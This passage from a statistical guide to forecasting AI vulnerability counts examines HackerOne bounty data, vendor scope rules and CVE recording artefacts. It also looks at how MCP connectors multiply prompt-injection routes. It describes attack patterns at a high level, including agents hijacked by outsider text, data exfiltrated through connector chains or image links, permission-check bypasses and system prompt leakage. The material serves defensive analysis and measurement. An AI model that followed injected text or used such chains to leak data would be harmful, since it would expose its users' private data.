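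This pulls the average down. Suppose 100 programmes receive two AI reports each. The next year they each receive two again, and 100 other programmes accept their first, one each. The average falls from 2 to 1.5, although no programme received fewer reports. The 16% fall is therefore weak evidence that AI products became safer, and the 73% rise may be an underestimate for the same reason.

Other parts of the 2025 data suggest that people were also searching harder for flaws. The share of surveyed researchers who work on AI systems rose from 9% to 19%. Total rewards for valid AI reports rose 339%, so the average reward per report rose about 42% (4.39/3.10). But HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* describes a panel where the bug hunter Justin Gardner said he thought many of the flaws came from companies building AI into their core business functions.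 Both explanations are plausible, and growth rates alone can't distinguish between them.

The 540% figure is the largest rise among the ten categories in HackerOne's chart, and the largest of ten changes will usually exaggerate the underlying trend. It also doesn't separate injections that hijack an agent from those that make a chatbot say something silly. Across all AI reports, HackerOne attributes 35% of the increase to safety problems such as ethical misuse, most of which would fall outside the strict count.

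### Check the 2025 figures against the 2026 report

The next annual report covers July 2025 to June 2026. On its summary page, HackerOne (2026) puts the growth in valid AI reports at 222% over two years. If the year to June 2024 is set at 100, the two reports together give this series:

| Year to June | Valid AI reports (2024 = 100) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | – |
| 2025 | 310 | 210% |
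| 2026 | 322 | 4% |

If these figures are taken at face value, AI reports nearly stopped growing in the second year. A forecaster who extended the 2025 growth rate for one more year would have expected 961 instead of 322. But the last row is right only if HackerOne counted the same things in both reports.

The 2025 and 2026 figures almost certainly rest on different ways of counting programmes. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, November 2026) quotes Kara Sprague as saying that programmes with AI assets in scope doubled in two years. The 2025 figures imply about 303 programmes at the start of that period (1,121/3.7). Doubling that gives 606, so if both figures counted the same thing, nearly half of the 1,121 programmes would have had to disappear within a year. The newer figure much more likely leaves out programmes that merely received an AI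 report.

The categories of AI report changed too. The 2025 chart includes "insecure output handling" and "overreliance" but has no category for system prompt leakage, in which an assistant reveals its hidden instructions. The 2026 summary refers to "improper output handling" and "misinformation", and reports a 557% rise in system prompt leakage over two years. HackerOne needed a 2024 figure to calculate that rise, so it probably went back and sorted older reports into the new categories. It may also have changed which reports it counted as AI reports.

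The 4% rise in AI reports is also doubtful because valid reports of all kinds rose by roughly 9%, from about 84,900 to 92,194. If AI reports rose only 4%, their share of the total fell in a year when companies were adding AI to more products. That would be surprising, though it is possible if, for instance, the easiest flaws were already gone.

A modest revision would change the conclusion. If the new sorting raised the 2024 total by half and left the 2025 total unchanged, the same 222% would mean second-year growth of 56% (3.22 × 1.5 / 3.10) rather than 4%. Forecasts therefore shouldn't treat the 4% figure as a HackerOne measurement.

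The 2026 comparison is more useful on its own, because HackerOne presumably used the same definition for its start and end figures. Reports grew 222% over two years, an average of 79% a year. The number of programmes doubled under the narrower definition, so reports per programme rose 61%, or about 27% a year, whereas the broader definition gave a one-year fall of 16%. The newer ratio is still imperfect, because some valid AI reports may come from programmes that don't list AI in scope.

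There is no comparable update for prompt injection, because the 2026 summary gives growth rates only for system prompt leakage, misinformation and improper output handling. HackerOne (2026) was still quoting the 540% rise in March 2026, when it launched a paid service that tests for prompt injection. That figure covers a period that ended in June 2025, and a newer one might not be comparable if HackerOne has moved some prompt injections into the system-prompt category. Forecasters need HackerOne's report counts for each category in all three years, sorted by the same rules.

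### Compare what each vendor accepts

Growth rates also depend on what each programme accepts as a valid report. The four largest assistant vendors draw the line in different places.

OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty programme for safety problems in March 2026. It accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. The programme is partly for problems that don't meet OpenAI's criteria for a security vulnerability, and OpenAI may move reports between this programme and its older security programme. The total for either programme alone can therefore change just because OpenAI sends reports to the other.

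Anthropic's rules of May 2026 cover flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and they exclude jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes. They don't mention prompt injection by name. An injection that steals keys through Claude Code could qualify as a flaw in the product, but one that only changes the model's answer probably wouldn't.

Press accounts of Google's AI bug bounty programme, which began in October 2025, seem to disagree on whether prompt injections qualify. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that they were out of scope. heise online's *Google* reported that injections qualify if the victim can't see them and they change the victim's account. Both can be right if Google excludes injections that affect only the model's output. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google staff admitted that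 the scope of its earlier rewards "wasn't always clear".

Microsoft's rules are the most detailed. In its severity guide, Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it leaks another user's data or acts on that user's behalf without any interaction, and important if the victim has to click something. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot, excludes injections that affect only the attacker.

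| Vendor | Injection reports that can qualify | Reports that normally don't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (safety programme) | Hijacks of a victim's agent that work at least 50% of the time | Less reliable attacks; jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its products' code, with a working demonstration | Jailbreaks and other problems of model content |
| Google | Hidden injections that change a victim's account | Injections that only affect content |
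| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | Injections that harm another user | Injections that affect only the attacker; system prompt leaks |

Sources differ on whether system prompt leakage counts as a vulnerability. It is the fastest-growing AI category in HackerOne's 2026 summary, and the leak in OpsTree REMS received a CVE record, but Microsoft doesn't consider the same behaviour a vulnerability. A forecaster who combined the three sources would count some leaks and ignore others depending on whose product they were in.

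### Watch for changes in the rules

A change in which reports are eligible can look like a change in the number of flaws. Suppose a vendor receives 100 working injection reports every year, of which 10 are critical, 20 important, 30 moderate and 40 harmful only to the attacker. If it accepts only critical and important reports, it records 30 valid reports a year. If it later accepts moderate ones too, the total doubles to 60, even though neither the software nor the reports have changed.

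Microsoft made this kind of change in February 2025, when its consumer Copilot programme began accepting moderate-severity flaws. Microsoft says its separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office version, accepts only critical and important ones. Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities* reported that the consumer programme had also widened from three vulnerability types to 14. Microsoft has revised the consumer programme's page 16 times since the programme opened in October 2023, including ten times in 2025. Some revisions only fixed links or wording, but anyone charting the programme's totals should mark the other revisions on the chart.

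Anthropic's count probably also has a break. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate disclosure programme, which had excluded adversarial testing of its models, and directed new reports to its bounty programme. The bounty total could rise after that date just because of this redirection.

OpenAI's 50% threshold can reduce the number of valid reports even if OpenAI never changes it. If a better model cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the attack no longer qualifies, but an attacker who could make five independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 92% of the time ($1 - 0.6^5$). Valid reports could therefore fall to zero while attackers who keep trying remain dangerous. Test results are also noisy near the threshold. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding five or more times.

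Bounty payments are no steadier than report counts. Heise online reported that Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, and researchers earned $400,000 at a single event in Tokyo that produced 70 valid reports. If the yearly figure includes the event, which seems likely, the event accounted for 45% of it. A second such event in one year could raise payments enough to look like a surge in vulnerabilities.

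### Build a series from one product's advisories

Tracking a single product's advisories avoids some of these problems, because the vendor and the type of software stay the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a reasonable choice, since it had 22 advisories in OWASP's survey. For each advisory, a forecaster should record the publication date, the first affected version, the first fixed version and the underlying cause.

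The cause matters because many advisories can describe the same weakness. Coding agents usually ask for permission before they run a risky command, and researchers may find one way around the check after another. In its May 2026 rules, Anthropic says that it is working on a broader fix for such bypasses in Claude Code and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that work will fix them. The invented series below shows what a similar episode could do to the count for a coding agent:

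| Quarter | Releases | Advisories | Underlying causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 2 |

In the third quarter, seven of the nine advisories describe ways around the same permission check. In the fourth, the vendor starts to replace the check and closes further reports about it. The number of advisories triples and then falls by 78%, while the number of causes barely changes. A forecaster would predict rapid growth from the data through the third quarter, but would think the problem was nearly solved from the last two quarters alone.

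The choice of unit also depends on each source's rules. Under the CNA rules, seven bypasses that the vendor can fix independently should get seven CVE numbers, but Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. The same quarter could add nine flaws to a CVE series and three to a bounty series. For the strict forecast question, the individual flaw is the right unit if each attack depends on injected text, but the column of causes helps show whether a burst is likely to continue.

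Each new release can introduce flaws, so more frequent releases give researchers more to find. In the table, causes per ten releases fall from 1.5 to 0.5. That might mean safer code, but the ratio would also fall if the vendor began splitting the same work into smaller releases. Releases also influence when researchers report. Anthropic treats features in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, and if that lowers the reward, some researchers may wait to report.

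A forecaster can use the version numbers in advisories to estimate how many flaws were present at a given time, which publication dates can't show. Let $K(t)$ be the number of advisories whose first affected version came out on or before date $t$ and whose first fixed version came out after it. A flaw introduced in March and fixed in September counts for that whole period, even if its advisory appeared in October. $K(t)$ is always too low for recent dates because some flaws in the latest versions are still undiscovered. The forecaster can correct for this by checking how much the counts for earlier dates rose over the following year as new advisories came out. The method doesn't work for fully hosted assistants, which usually have no public version history.

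Vendors don't issue advisories for some behaviour because they hold the user responsible for it. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability because the user turned the mode on. Manifold Security, by contrast, raised its severity rating for users who had enabled a similar setting in Claude for Chrome. If more people let agents act without approval and vendors follow Anthropic's approach, harmful hijacks could become more common while fewer of them qualify for an advisory.

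## Separate the growth of searching from the growth of flaws

In the chain $R = F \cdot d \cdot r \cdot p$, a CVE count can rise because software contains more flaws ($F$), because people find and report more of them ($d$ and $r$), or because more of the reported flaws get a CVE record ($p$). So two forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from the same rise.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from an AI research group, contains about 106,000 CVE records from January to November, 2.5 times the number for the same months of 2025. Trend Micro (2026) attributes the surge to all three causes: AI models that search decades of old code, organisations cataloguing flaws that previously had no CVE number, and a growing number of products, some of them partly written by AI. The causes are also linked. The same models can add bugs to new software and find old bugs in existing software,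 so their spread raises $F$ and $d$ together.

The forecast is for a number of records, so it should include growth from searching and recording. Separating the causes still matters because they probably won't last equally long. An organisation that is numbering its old advisories will eventually run out of them, while new products keep bringing new flaws.

### Evidence of more searching

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave large software makers access through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVE records of 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. Before the announcement, these organisations had published at most about 490 in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the earlier peak. The timing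 fits AI-assisted discovery, but Epoch acknowledges that more interest in looking for bugs may explain part of the rise.

Microsoft is a clearer case because its range of products changed little. The security group Cisco Talos put Microsoft's monthly total before June at about 100 flaws, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. In October Microsoft fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company attributes the volume to language models.

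A looser standard for what counts as a flaw probably doesn't explain the rise. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), published in May, said that the company was not changing its criteria and that AI was finding more issues in code its engineers had already studied closely. Microsoft's software can't have become 14 times as flawed since the spring, so most of the increase must come from more searching. Data on exploited flaws also supports this explanation. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws as in 2025, but the number marked as exploited fell from 23 to 21.

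However, a large release does not prove that the flaws were found using AI. In April, Microsoft told CRN that an unusually large batch did not reflect a significant increase in flaws found using AI.

Nobody knows what share of the year's records AI accounts for. CyberScoop (2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 as AI-assisted discoveries, which is 3% of the records Epoch has for those months. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers said in November that AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". The 3% figure can include only flaws that someone has linked to an AI tool, and Bressers was speaking after several months of much faster growth.

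Wordfence, which runs a bounty programme for WordPress software, asks researchers whether they used AI. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share who said they had rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% the following spring. Submissions rose to 5.53 times their October level. If 34% of them involved no AI, there were 1.9 times as many submissions without AI as there were submissions of any kind in October (0.34 × 5.53). Either researchers were also searching harder without AI, or many of them didn't mention that they had used it.

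Some of the growth also began too early for current AI tools to explain it. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits a segmented Poisson model, which looks for dates when the growth rate changed, to monthly CVE totals since 2017. With a single change at month $\tau$, such a model has the form

$$\log E[y_t] = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

where $E[y_t]$ is the expected count in month $t$, $b$ is the growth rate before the change and $b + c$ the rate after it. A statistical criterion that penalises extra complexity selects the best version. The growth rate rose in October 2022. Empirical Security also examined the 100 most prolific CNAs one by one and found that only 24 had measurably accelerated in the previous 18 months.

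The model assumes exponential growth between changes, which can't continue indefinitely, and Empirical Security warns that it predicts future numbers poorly. A plain Poisson model also underestimates noise. For an average of 1,085 records a week, it implies a standard deviation of about 33 ($\sqrt{1085}$), but Gamblin measured 346 in early 2026. The upward trend accounts for part of the difference, and CNAs that publish in large batches account for more. The model may therefore wrongly classify a few busy months as a lasting change. Empirical Security also looked for a flood of records before it had fully arrived, since monthly records tripled between April and November.

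### Evidence of changes in recording

GitHub and VulnCheck accounted for most of the excess in early 2026. GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in open-source projects, published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. VulnCheck published 837, up from 26. Gamblin attributes GitHub's rise to a larger team and a campaign to assign CVE numbers to existing advisories, and expects the growth to level off once the campaign is complete.

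GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) describes a surge of new reports, from about 550 private vulnerability reports a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. GitHub kept granting numbers to 91–94% of requests, so it probably didn't lower its standards. This account and Gamblin's can both be right, since Gamblin's data end in April. A forecaster can test them by comparing the date of each GitHub record with that of the advisory behind it, because a record from the campaign will have a much older advisory.

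Changes in recording can also lower one year's count and distort the next year's growth. CVE publications in November 2025 were 25% below the year before, partly because the WordPress security firm Patchstack slowed down during an internal migration (Gooding, 2025, *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*). In Epoch's data, October and November 2026 have almost the same number of records, but October's total is 4.0 times that of a year earlier and November's is 5.7 times. Most of this apparent acceleration comes from the low count in November 2025.

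Findings can also accumulate long before they become CVE records. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. The Next Web reports that by July, Anthropic's public ledger listed only 1,611 findings, of which 126 had become CVE records. If a tenth of the findings without CVE records eventually received them, later totals would rise by about 2,300 without any further searching.

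NIST's decision to add details to fewer records in the US database does not reduce the CVE total, but it affects any count by severity, product or weakness type. NIST prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software that the federal government uses, and "critical software" as defined by executive order, according to AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed*. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Many small open-source agent tools probably fall outside all three priorities.

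Gaps in scoring can be mistaken for changes in the software. Trend Micro cites an analysis of the US database in which the share of critical flaws fell from about 13% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. Epoch uses the scores in the CVE Program's own files, which show a fall only from 9.5% to 8.3%. The steeper fall is probably due in part to which records received a score. In Epoch's data, the share of records without a usable score rose from 2.3% in March 2026 to 8.7% in November, so recent counts of severe flaws are somewhat too low.

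### Take the class's share of all CVE records

The simplest correction is to divide the growth in CVE records for one class of flaws by the growth in all CVE records. If searching and recording increase equally for every kind of software, they raise both numbers by the same factor, which cancels out.

Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, TrendAI's report on AI security, counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025, an increase of 34.6%. Records of all kinds rose 17.9%. The relative growth is

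$$\frac{1.346}{1.179} \approx 1.14$$

so AI-related records grew about 14% more than the total did, and their share rose from 3.9% to 4.4%. The result depends on whose total the forecaster uses. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* puts the overall increase at 21%, which would reduce the relative growth to 11%.

The correction fails when people search for one class of flaw much harder than for the rest. In 2021 Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning library, and the AI share of all records jumped from 0.98% to 2.42%. The formula would have shown AI flaws growing 2.5 times as fast as the total, but Girnus and colleagues call the spike artificial.

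In 2026 the error is probably in the opposite direction. TrendAI forecast 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related records for the year. Even 3,600 would be only 3.4% of the records Epoch has through November, down from 4.4%. That drop would make AI products seem to have improved, when in fact Microsoft and others had searched their older software much harder. The correction is reasonable for 2025, when effort shifted less, but a forecaster would need to check where the additional records came from before extending it to 2026.

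TrendAI's class also represents prompt injection poorly. Of its 6,086 records since 2018, 51% concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, where most flaws are memory errors in drivers and similar code. Only 6% concern "Agentic AI", which grew from 74 records to 263 in 2025, a threefold rise even after dividing by the growth of all records (3.55/1.179). A forecaster who used the 14% figure for agents would miss nearly all of that rise.

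The agentic category isn't a strict count either, because it can include ordinary flaws in agent software. Only 664 of the 6,086 records have a weakness label in TrendAI's data, and prompt injection is not among the ten most common labels. The top labels, such as cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in someone else's browser), are familiar from ordinary web software.

The method used to classify flaws can affect the count more than the correction does. Girnus et al. searched by keyword, checked the matches with a language model, and found 95 flaws in MCP servers in 2025. He et al. filtered their keyword results by hand and kept 24 records, for a period two months longer. A change of method between two years could therefore easily affect the count more than a relative growth of 14% would.

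### Hold the set of CNAs fixed

A second correction counts only records from CNAs that were active throughout the period. It removes growth from newcomers, and it assumes that the remaining CNAs apply the same rules with the same diligence each year. GitHub and VulnCheck both violated that assumption in early 2026, so a forecaster might leave them out. Combining Epoch's totals with Gamblin's figures for individual CNAs gives:

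| CNAs included | January–April 2025 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,941 | 20,264 | +27% |
| All except GitHub and VulnCheck | 15,130 | 15,114 | 0% |
| All except GitHub, VulnCheck, Patchstack and MITRE | 10,088 | 11,993 | +19% |

The growth disappears without GitHub and VulnCheck. But Patchstack and MITRE published far fewer records than the year before, and leaving them out as well brings most of the growth back. Removing only the fastest-growing publishers almost guarantees that little growth will remain. The forecaster should choose which publishers to exclude before looking at the counts, or show the result for several choices.

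Even in a well-chosen set of organisations, one can change how it assigns CVEs. Linux became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in February 2024 and then assigned CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes, many of which may have had no security impact. Linux is one of Epoch's 21 organisations, so a time series for that group has a break in 2024.

Tracking a fixed group of CNAs, as Epoch does, doesn't remove the effect of search effort. Severe records from all CNAs rose 85% between March and July 2026, from 2,926 to 5,421. The 21 organisations in Epoch's group published no more than about 490 of the March records and about 2,500 of the July ones, so the other CNAs' output rose by at most a fifth. The group's output probably grew so much faster because it includes several of the companies that first received the strongest search tools.

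For agent flaws, leaving out the fast-growing publishers would also remove much of the data from an already small series, because VulnCheck publishes a large share of the records labelled as prompt injection. It is better to calculate the growth both with and without VulnCheck.

### Follow a fixed set of products

A fixed list of products, like the one suggested for the wide count, removes the growth that comes from new software. This method works only if the products stay much the same and people search them equally hard. Microsoft's October total shows how badly the second condition can fail, and Firefox shows how many more bugs a better model can find. Anthropic's models found 22 of the vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148. According to Gamblin, a newer model found 271 older bugs that Mozilla fixed in version 150.

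Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, provide some support for this. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl and that only one survived the maintainers' review. But Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, says that running different models over time keeps turning up more bugs. Old code may therefore produce several waves of vulnerability records, one for each substantial improvement in the models.

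Agents fit this pattern less well because most of their code is new and changes quickly. An assistant that gains ten connectors in a year is hardly the same product. A product list fixed in 2024 would also omit many agents that people use now. The forecaster can start a new fixed list each year and follow each one separately. This at least shows whether newer products accumulate records faster in their first year than older products did in theirs.

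A better test would also hold the search effort fixed, by running the same model with the same instructions and computing budget on each year's version of a product and checking the findings by hand. An increase in confirmed flaws would then mostly reflect changes in the software. The test would still miss flaws that the model isn't able to find, but that limit would be the same each year.

### Divide by reporters or programmes

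Where no such test exists, the number of people searching can serve as a rough measure of effort. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) gives GitHub's figures for the first quarter of 2026. Vulnerability reports quadrupled compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of reporters more than doubled, so reports per reporter less than doubled. The number of code repositories that received reports also more than doubled, so reports per repository less than doubled too.

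Dividing by both would be wrong because a new reporter often brings a new repository, so part of the same growth would be removed twice. The result would be a factor of about one (4/(2 × 2)), which would suggest that flaws had not become more common.

The correction assumes that one reporter does the same amount of searching in both periods. AI makes that unlikely, since a person with a good model can examine far more code than before. The remaining rise of up to twofold might therefore come entirely from better tools. Dividing by the number of bounty programmes has a similar problem, because a programme can attract more researchers without changing its scope. The changes of definition in HackerOne's figures are a further problem with that method.

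Dividing by the number of reporters can also remove real growth. Researchers look where they expect to find flaws, so if agents become easier to hijack, more people will look for ways to hijack them. Reports and reporters might then both double, and the corrected figure would show no change. Growth in reports per reporter is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the growth of flaws, so a forecaster should use it alongside the raw count, not instead of it.

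## Estimate how connectors enlarge the attack surface

Besides correcting CVE counts for search effort, a forecaster can start from the software and estimate how many hijacking flaws to expect as agents gain connectors. The estimate depends on what the forecaster counts, because the number of ways to attack one installation grows much faster than the number of CVE records for the whole industry.

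### Identify sources, sinks and private data

A source is content that an outsider can write and the agent will read, such as incoming email, a public web page or a bug report. A sink is an action or an outgoing channel, such as running a command, changing a file or sending a message. Private data is anything the agent can read that the outsider should not see. Some attacks need only a source and a sink, as when text on a web page makes an agent delete files. Stealing information also requires private data, and the sink must be able to send that data out.

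In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls that combination the lethal trifecta and describes the possible outgoing channels as "almost limitless", since even loading an image can leak data in its web address. A single connector can have all three properties. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, open private repositories, and propose code changes that exposed the private repositories' contents. Users can also create the trifecta by combining tools from different suppliers, which MCP encourages.

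An agent's built-in tools also add to its attack surface. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a general command-running tool that can fetch a web page, read a local file and send the file's contents elsewhere. An agent with such a tool has the whole trifecta before anyone adds a connector.

### Count the routes within one deployment

A deployment here means one agent with the connectors a user or company has set up for it. If the agent reads everything into the same context, text from any source could in principle trigger any sink, so $s$ sources and $k$ sinks create $s \times k$ routes. Three sources and two sinks create six routes, and doubling both creates 24. If a fixed share of connectors are sources and a fixed share are sinks, the number of routes grows with the square of the number of connectors.

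The chance of having the full trifecta grows differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connector reads outsider content with probability 0.5, holds private data with probability 0.4 and can send data out with probability 0.3, all independently. The chance that a deployment with $n$ connectors has all three properties somewhere is

$$P(n) = (1 - 0.5^n)(1 - 0.6^n)(1 - 0.7^n)$$

Each bracket is the chance that at least one connector has the relevant property. The expected number of routes from a source to an outgoing channel is $0.5n \times 0.3n = 0.15n^2$.

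| Connectors | Chance of all three properties | Expected routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 74% | 3.75 |
| 10 | 96% | 15 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60 |

The second connector adds 18 percentage points to the chance that a deployment has the trifecta, while the eleventh to the twentieth together add about three. Once most deployments have the trifecta, the number of exposed deployments can grow only as fast as the total number of deployments. Each deployment's attack routes keep multiplying as it adds connectors, which gives attackers more options and defenders more to check.

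In real connectors, the three properties are not independent. An email connector often reads outsiders' messages, holds private ones and sends new ones. If every connector that could send data out also had the other two properties, the chance that a deployment has all three would be $1 - 0.7^n$, or 30% with one connector, 51% with two and 97% with ten. Similarity between the connectors in a deployment lowers the chance. Suppose each connector reads outsider content with probability 0.9 in half of all deployments and 0.1 in the other half, perhaps those for internal company work. The average is still 0.5, but the chance of all three properties falls from 74% to 54% with five connectors and from 96% to 80% with ten.

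Not every route is usable. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools each, nine of them by randomly combining tools from different servers. They tried each chain ten times with an agent that acted without approval. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The chain that always failed combined tools for web pages, work plans and a music collection, and the researchers concluded that related tools are easier to chain.

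*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of tools within single MCP servers, where the number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of tools. Its scanner made 9,871 decisions about whether one tool could feed or enable another, and 79% were rejections. If the scanner always accepted about a fifth of pairs, there would be fewer usable pairs, but their number would still grow quadratically. The accepted share probably falls as agents connect to more unrelated services, which would make growth slower than quadratic.

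### Replace the invented shares with measured ones

Zhao and colleagues also provide measured shares that can replace the invented ones. They collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools, had a language model label each tool from its description, and tested the risky-looking ones in a real agent. Three reviewers checked the labels at both stages. Testing confirmed the risk in 1,062 of the 5,666 tools that had looked risky from their descriptions. Of the 1,360 servers, 128 (9.4%) read outsider content, 155 (11.4%) reached private data and 96 (7.1%) could send data out, but only two did all three.

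If the three properties were independent, about 15 servers would both read outsider content and reach private data (128 × 155 / 1,360), but the researchers found four. The other two pairs of properties are about half as common as independence predicts, so these connectors tend to specialise. This makes little difference in larger deployments. The chance that ten randomly chosen connectors have all three properties between them is 23% assuming independence and 21% using the actual overlaps.

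The shares matter far more, and they are probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that were hard to obtain, and others needed elaborate setups or ran unreliably. If the researchers could not test any of that 30%, and those servers resembled the rest, the chance with ten connectors would be 42%.

The security company Pynt reported a much steeper rise in risk as connectors are added. Yosef's *Quantifying MCP Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* looked for two properties, untrusted input and sensitive capabilities, and rated 9% of single connectors high-risk. According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a summary of the study, the chance of a vulnerable configuration rose to 36% with two connectors and about 92% with ten.

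| Connectors | Invented shares | Zhao et al., as measured | Zhao et al., adjusted for untested servers | Pynt (two properties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.5% | 1% | 36% |
| 5 | 74% | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| 10 | 96% | 23% | 42% | 92% |

Pynt's risk figures for combinations of connectors are higher than its figures for individual connectors imply. Pynt found sensitive operations in 72% of connectors, but according to its summary, only 13% accepted input from unsafe sources. A vulnerable combination needs at least one connector that accepts unsafe input. The chance that two random connectors include one is $1 - 0.87^2$, or 24%, and with ten connectors it is 75%. Pynt may have defined unsafe input more broadly for combinations, or given popular connectors more weight. If about 22% of connectors accepted unsafe input, the same calculation would reproduce Pynt's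 figures for two or more connectors.

The 92% figure is the chance that a risky combination exists, whether or not anyone attacks it, and this chance rises more slowly as connectors are added. VentureBeat was wrong to report it as "a 92% probability of exploitation" and to write that the threat "compounds exponentially".

People don't choose connectors at random. Zhao and colleagues describe web fetching, local files and Gmail as a typical office setup, and anyone who installs all three has the trifecta. A forecast of exposure therefore needs to account for which connectors people use together, as well as what each one can do.

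### Count products across the industry

A flaw in a connector gets one CVE record whether ten people or ten million have installed it. If there are $N$ distinct products and each receives $\lambda$ records a year on average, the total is

$$R = N \times \lambda$$

If the average number of records per product stays the same, doubling the number of products doubles the records. More installations affect the count only indirectly, because popular products attract more researchers.

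The quadratic growth in routes mostly doesn't show up in CVE records. When a user combines three individually sound connectors into a trifecta, it isn't clear whose product has the flaw. Willison writes that vendors can do nothing to protect people who mix tools this way. Zha and colleagues reported a chain in a popular browser-automation server that could upload a local file to an attacker's page. The vendor called the report out of scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handled file uploads.

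Even when one vendor controls the whole product, a single fix can close many routes. An assistant with ten sources and six sinks has 60 routes, but securing the six sinks would close all of them. Willison notes that vendors usually respond to these reports by locking down the outgoing channel. Under the CNA rules, flaws that a vendor can fix independently get separate CVE numbers, so a product's CVE count should grow roughly with its number of sources or sinks, not its number of routes.

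### Measure the growth in connectors

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, has the best series. It counts 4,888 public MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,436 in February 2026, a 36-fold rise in 13 months. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million, though Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data, and downloads measure installations, not use by agents. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, so sinks are now a larger share of what people install.

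The 36-fold figure may be somewhat too high. Stein collected the older servers in October 2025, so the early months exclude any that developers had deleted by then. The starting point was also tiny, because Anthropic had released the protocol only in November 2024.

Counts for 2026 vary with the unit:

- SerpApi, a company that sells search data, put the total at roughly 9,400 to more than 17,000 servers across the major registries in the first half of the year.
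- gentic.news reported 9,652 servers in the official registry on 24 May and 15,926 code repositories with the MCP server tag on GitHub.
- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, cites an estimate from the scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 servers reachable over the internet in May.

Some sources count listings, while others count code projects or running servers, so comparing one source's total for May with another's for December could show growth or decline where there was none. Cleaning also changes the total. Zha and colleagues started with 17,972 candidates and kept 10,121 after removing dead links, entries without tools and duplicates. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) drew over two-thirds of its 6,137 server projects from three marketplaces, so a single directory's policies can also affect the total. The safest growth estimate comes from one directory's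 history, cleaned the same way each time.

None of these sources measures connectors per agent, which a forecaster needs to calculate the number of routes. Servers are not getting much bigger, averaging 9.0 tools in Zhao and colleagues' collection, 8.9 in Zha and colleagues' and 9.2 in Stein's, so the growth in tools has come from more servers. To learn how many servers a typical agent uses, a forecaster could sample published configuration files or ask companies what they have installed. Until then, it is better to calculate exposure for two, five and ten connectors than to pick one number.

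### Compare the scans of MCP servers

Several teams have scanned MCP servers for flaws, and their results differ greatly. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara et al., 2026) ran automated code checkers, while *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) counted a flaw only after an agent had triggered it from a written prompt.

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python code repositories | Repositories with at least one weakness flagged | 191 (86%) |
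| Zha and colleagues | 100 servers drawn from 10,121 | Flaws reproduced on a test machine | 124 |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Reportable flaws after live testing | 68 |
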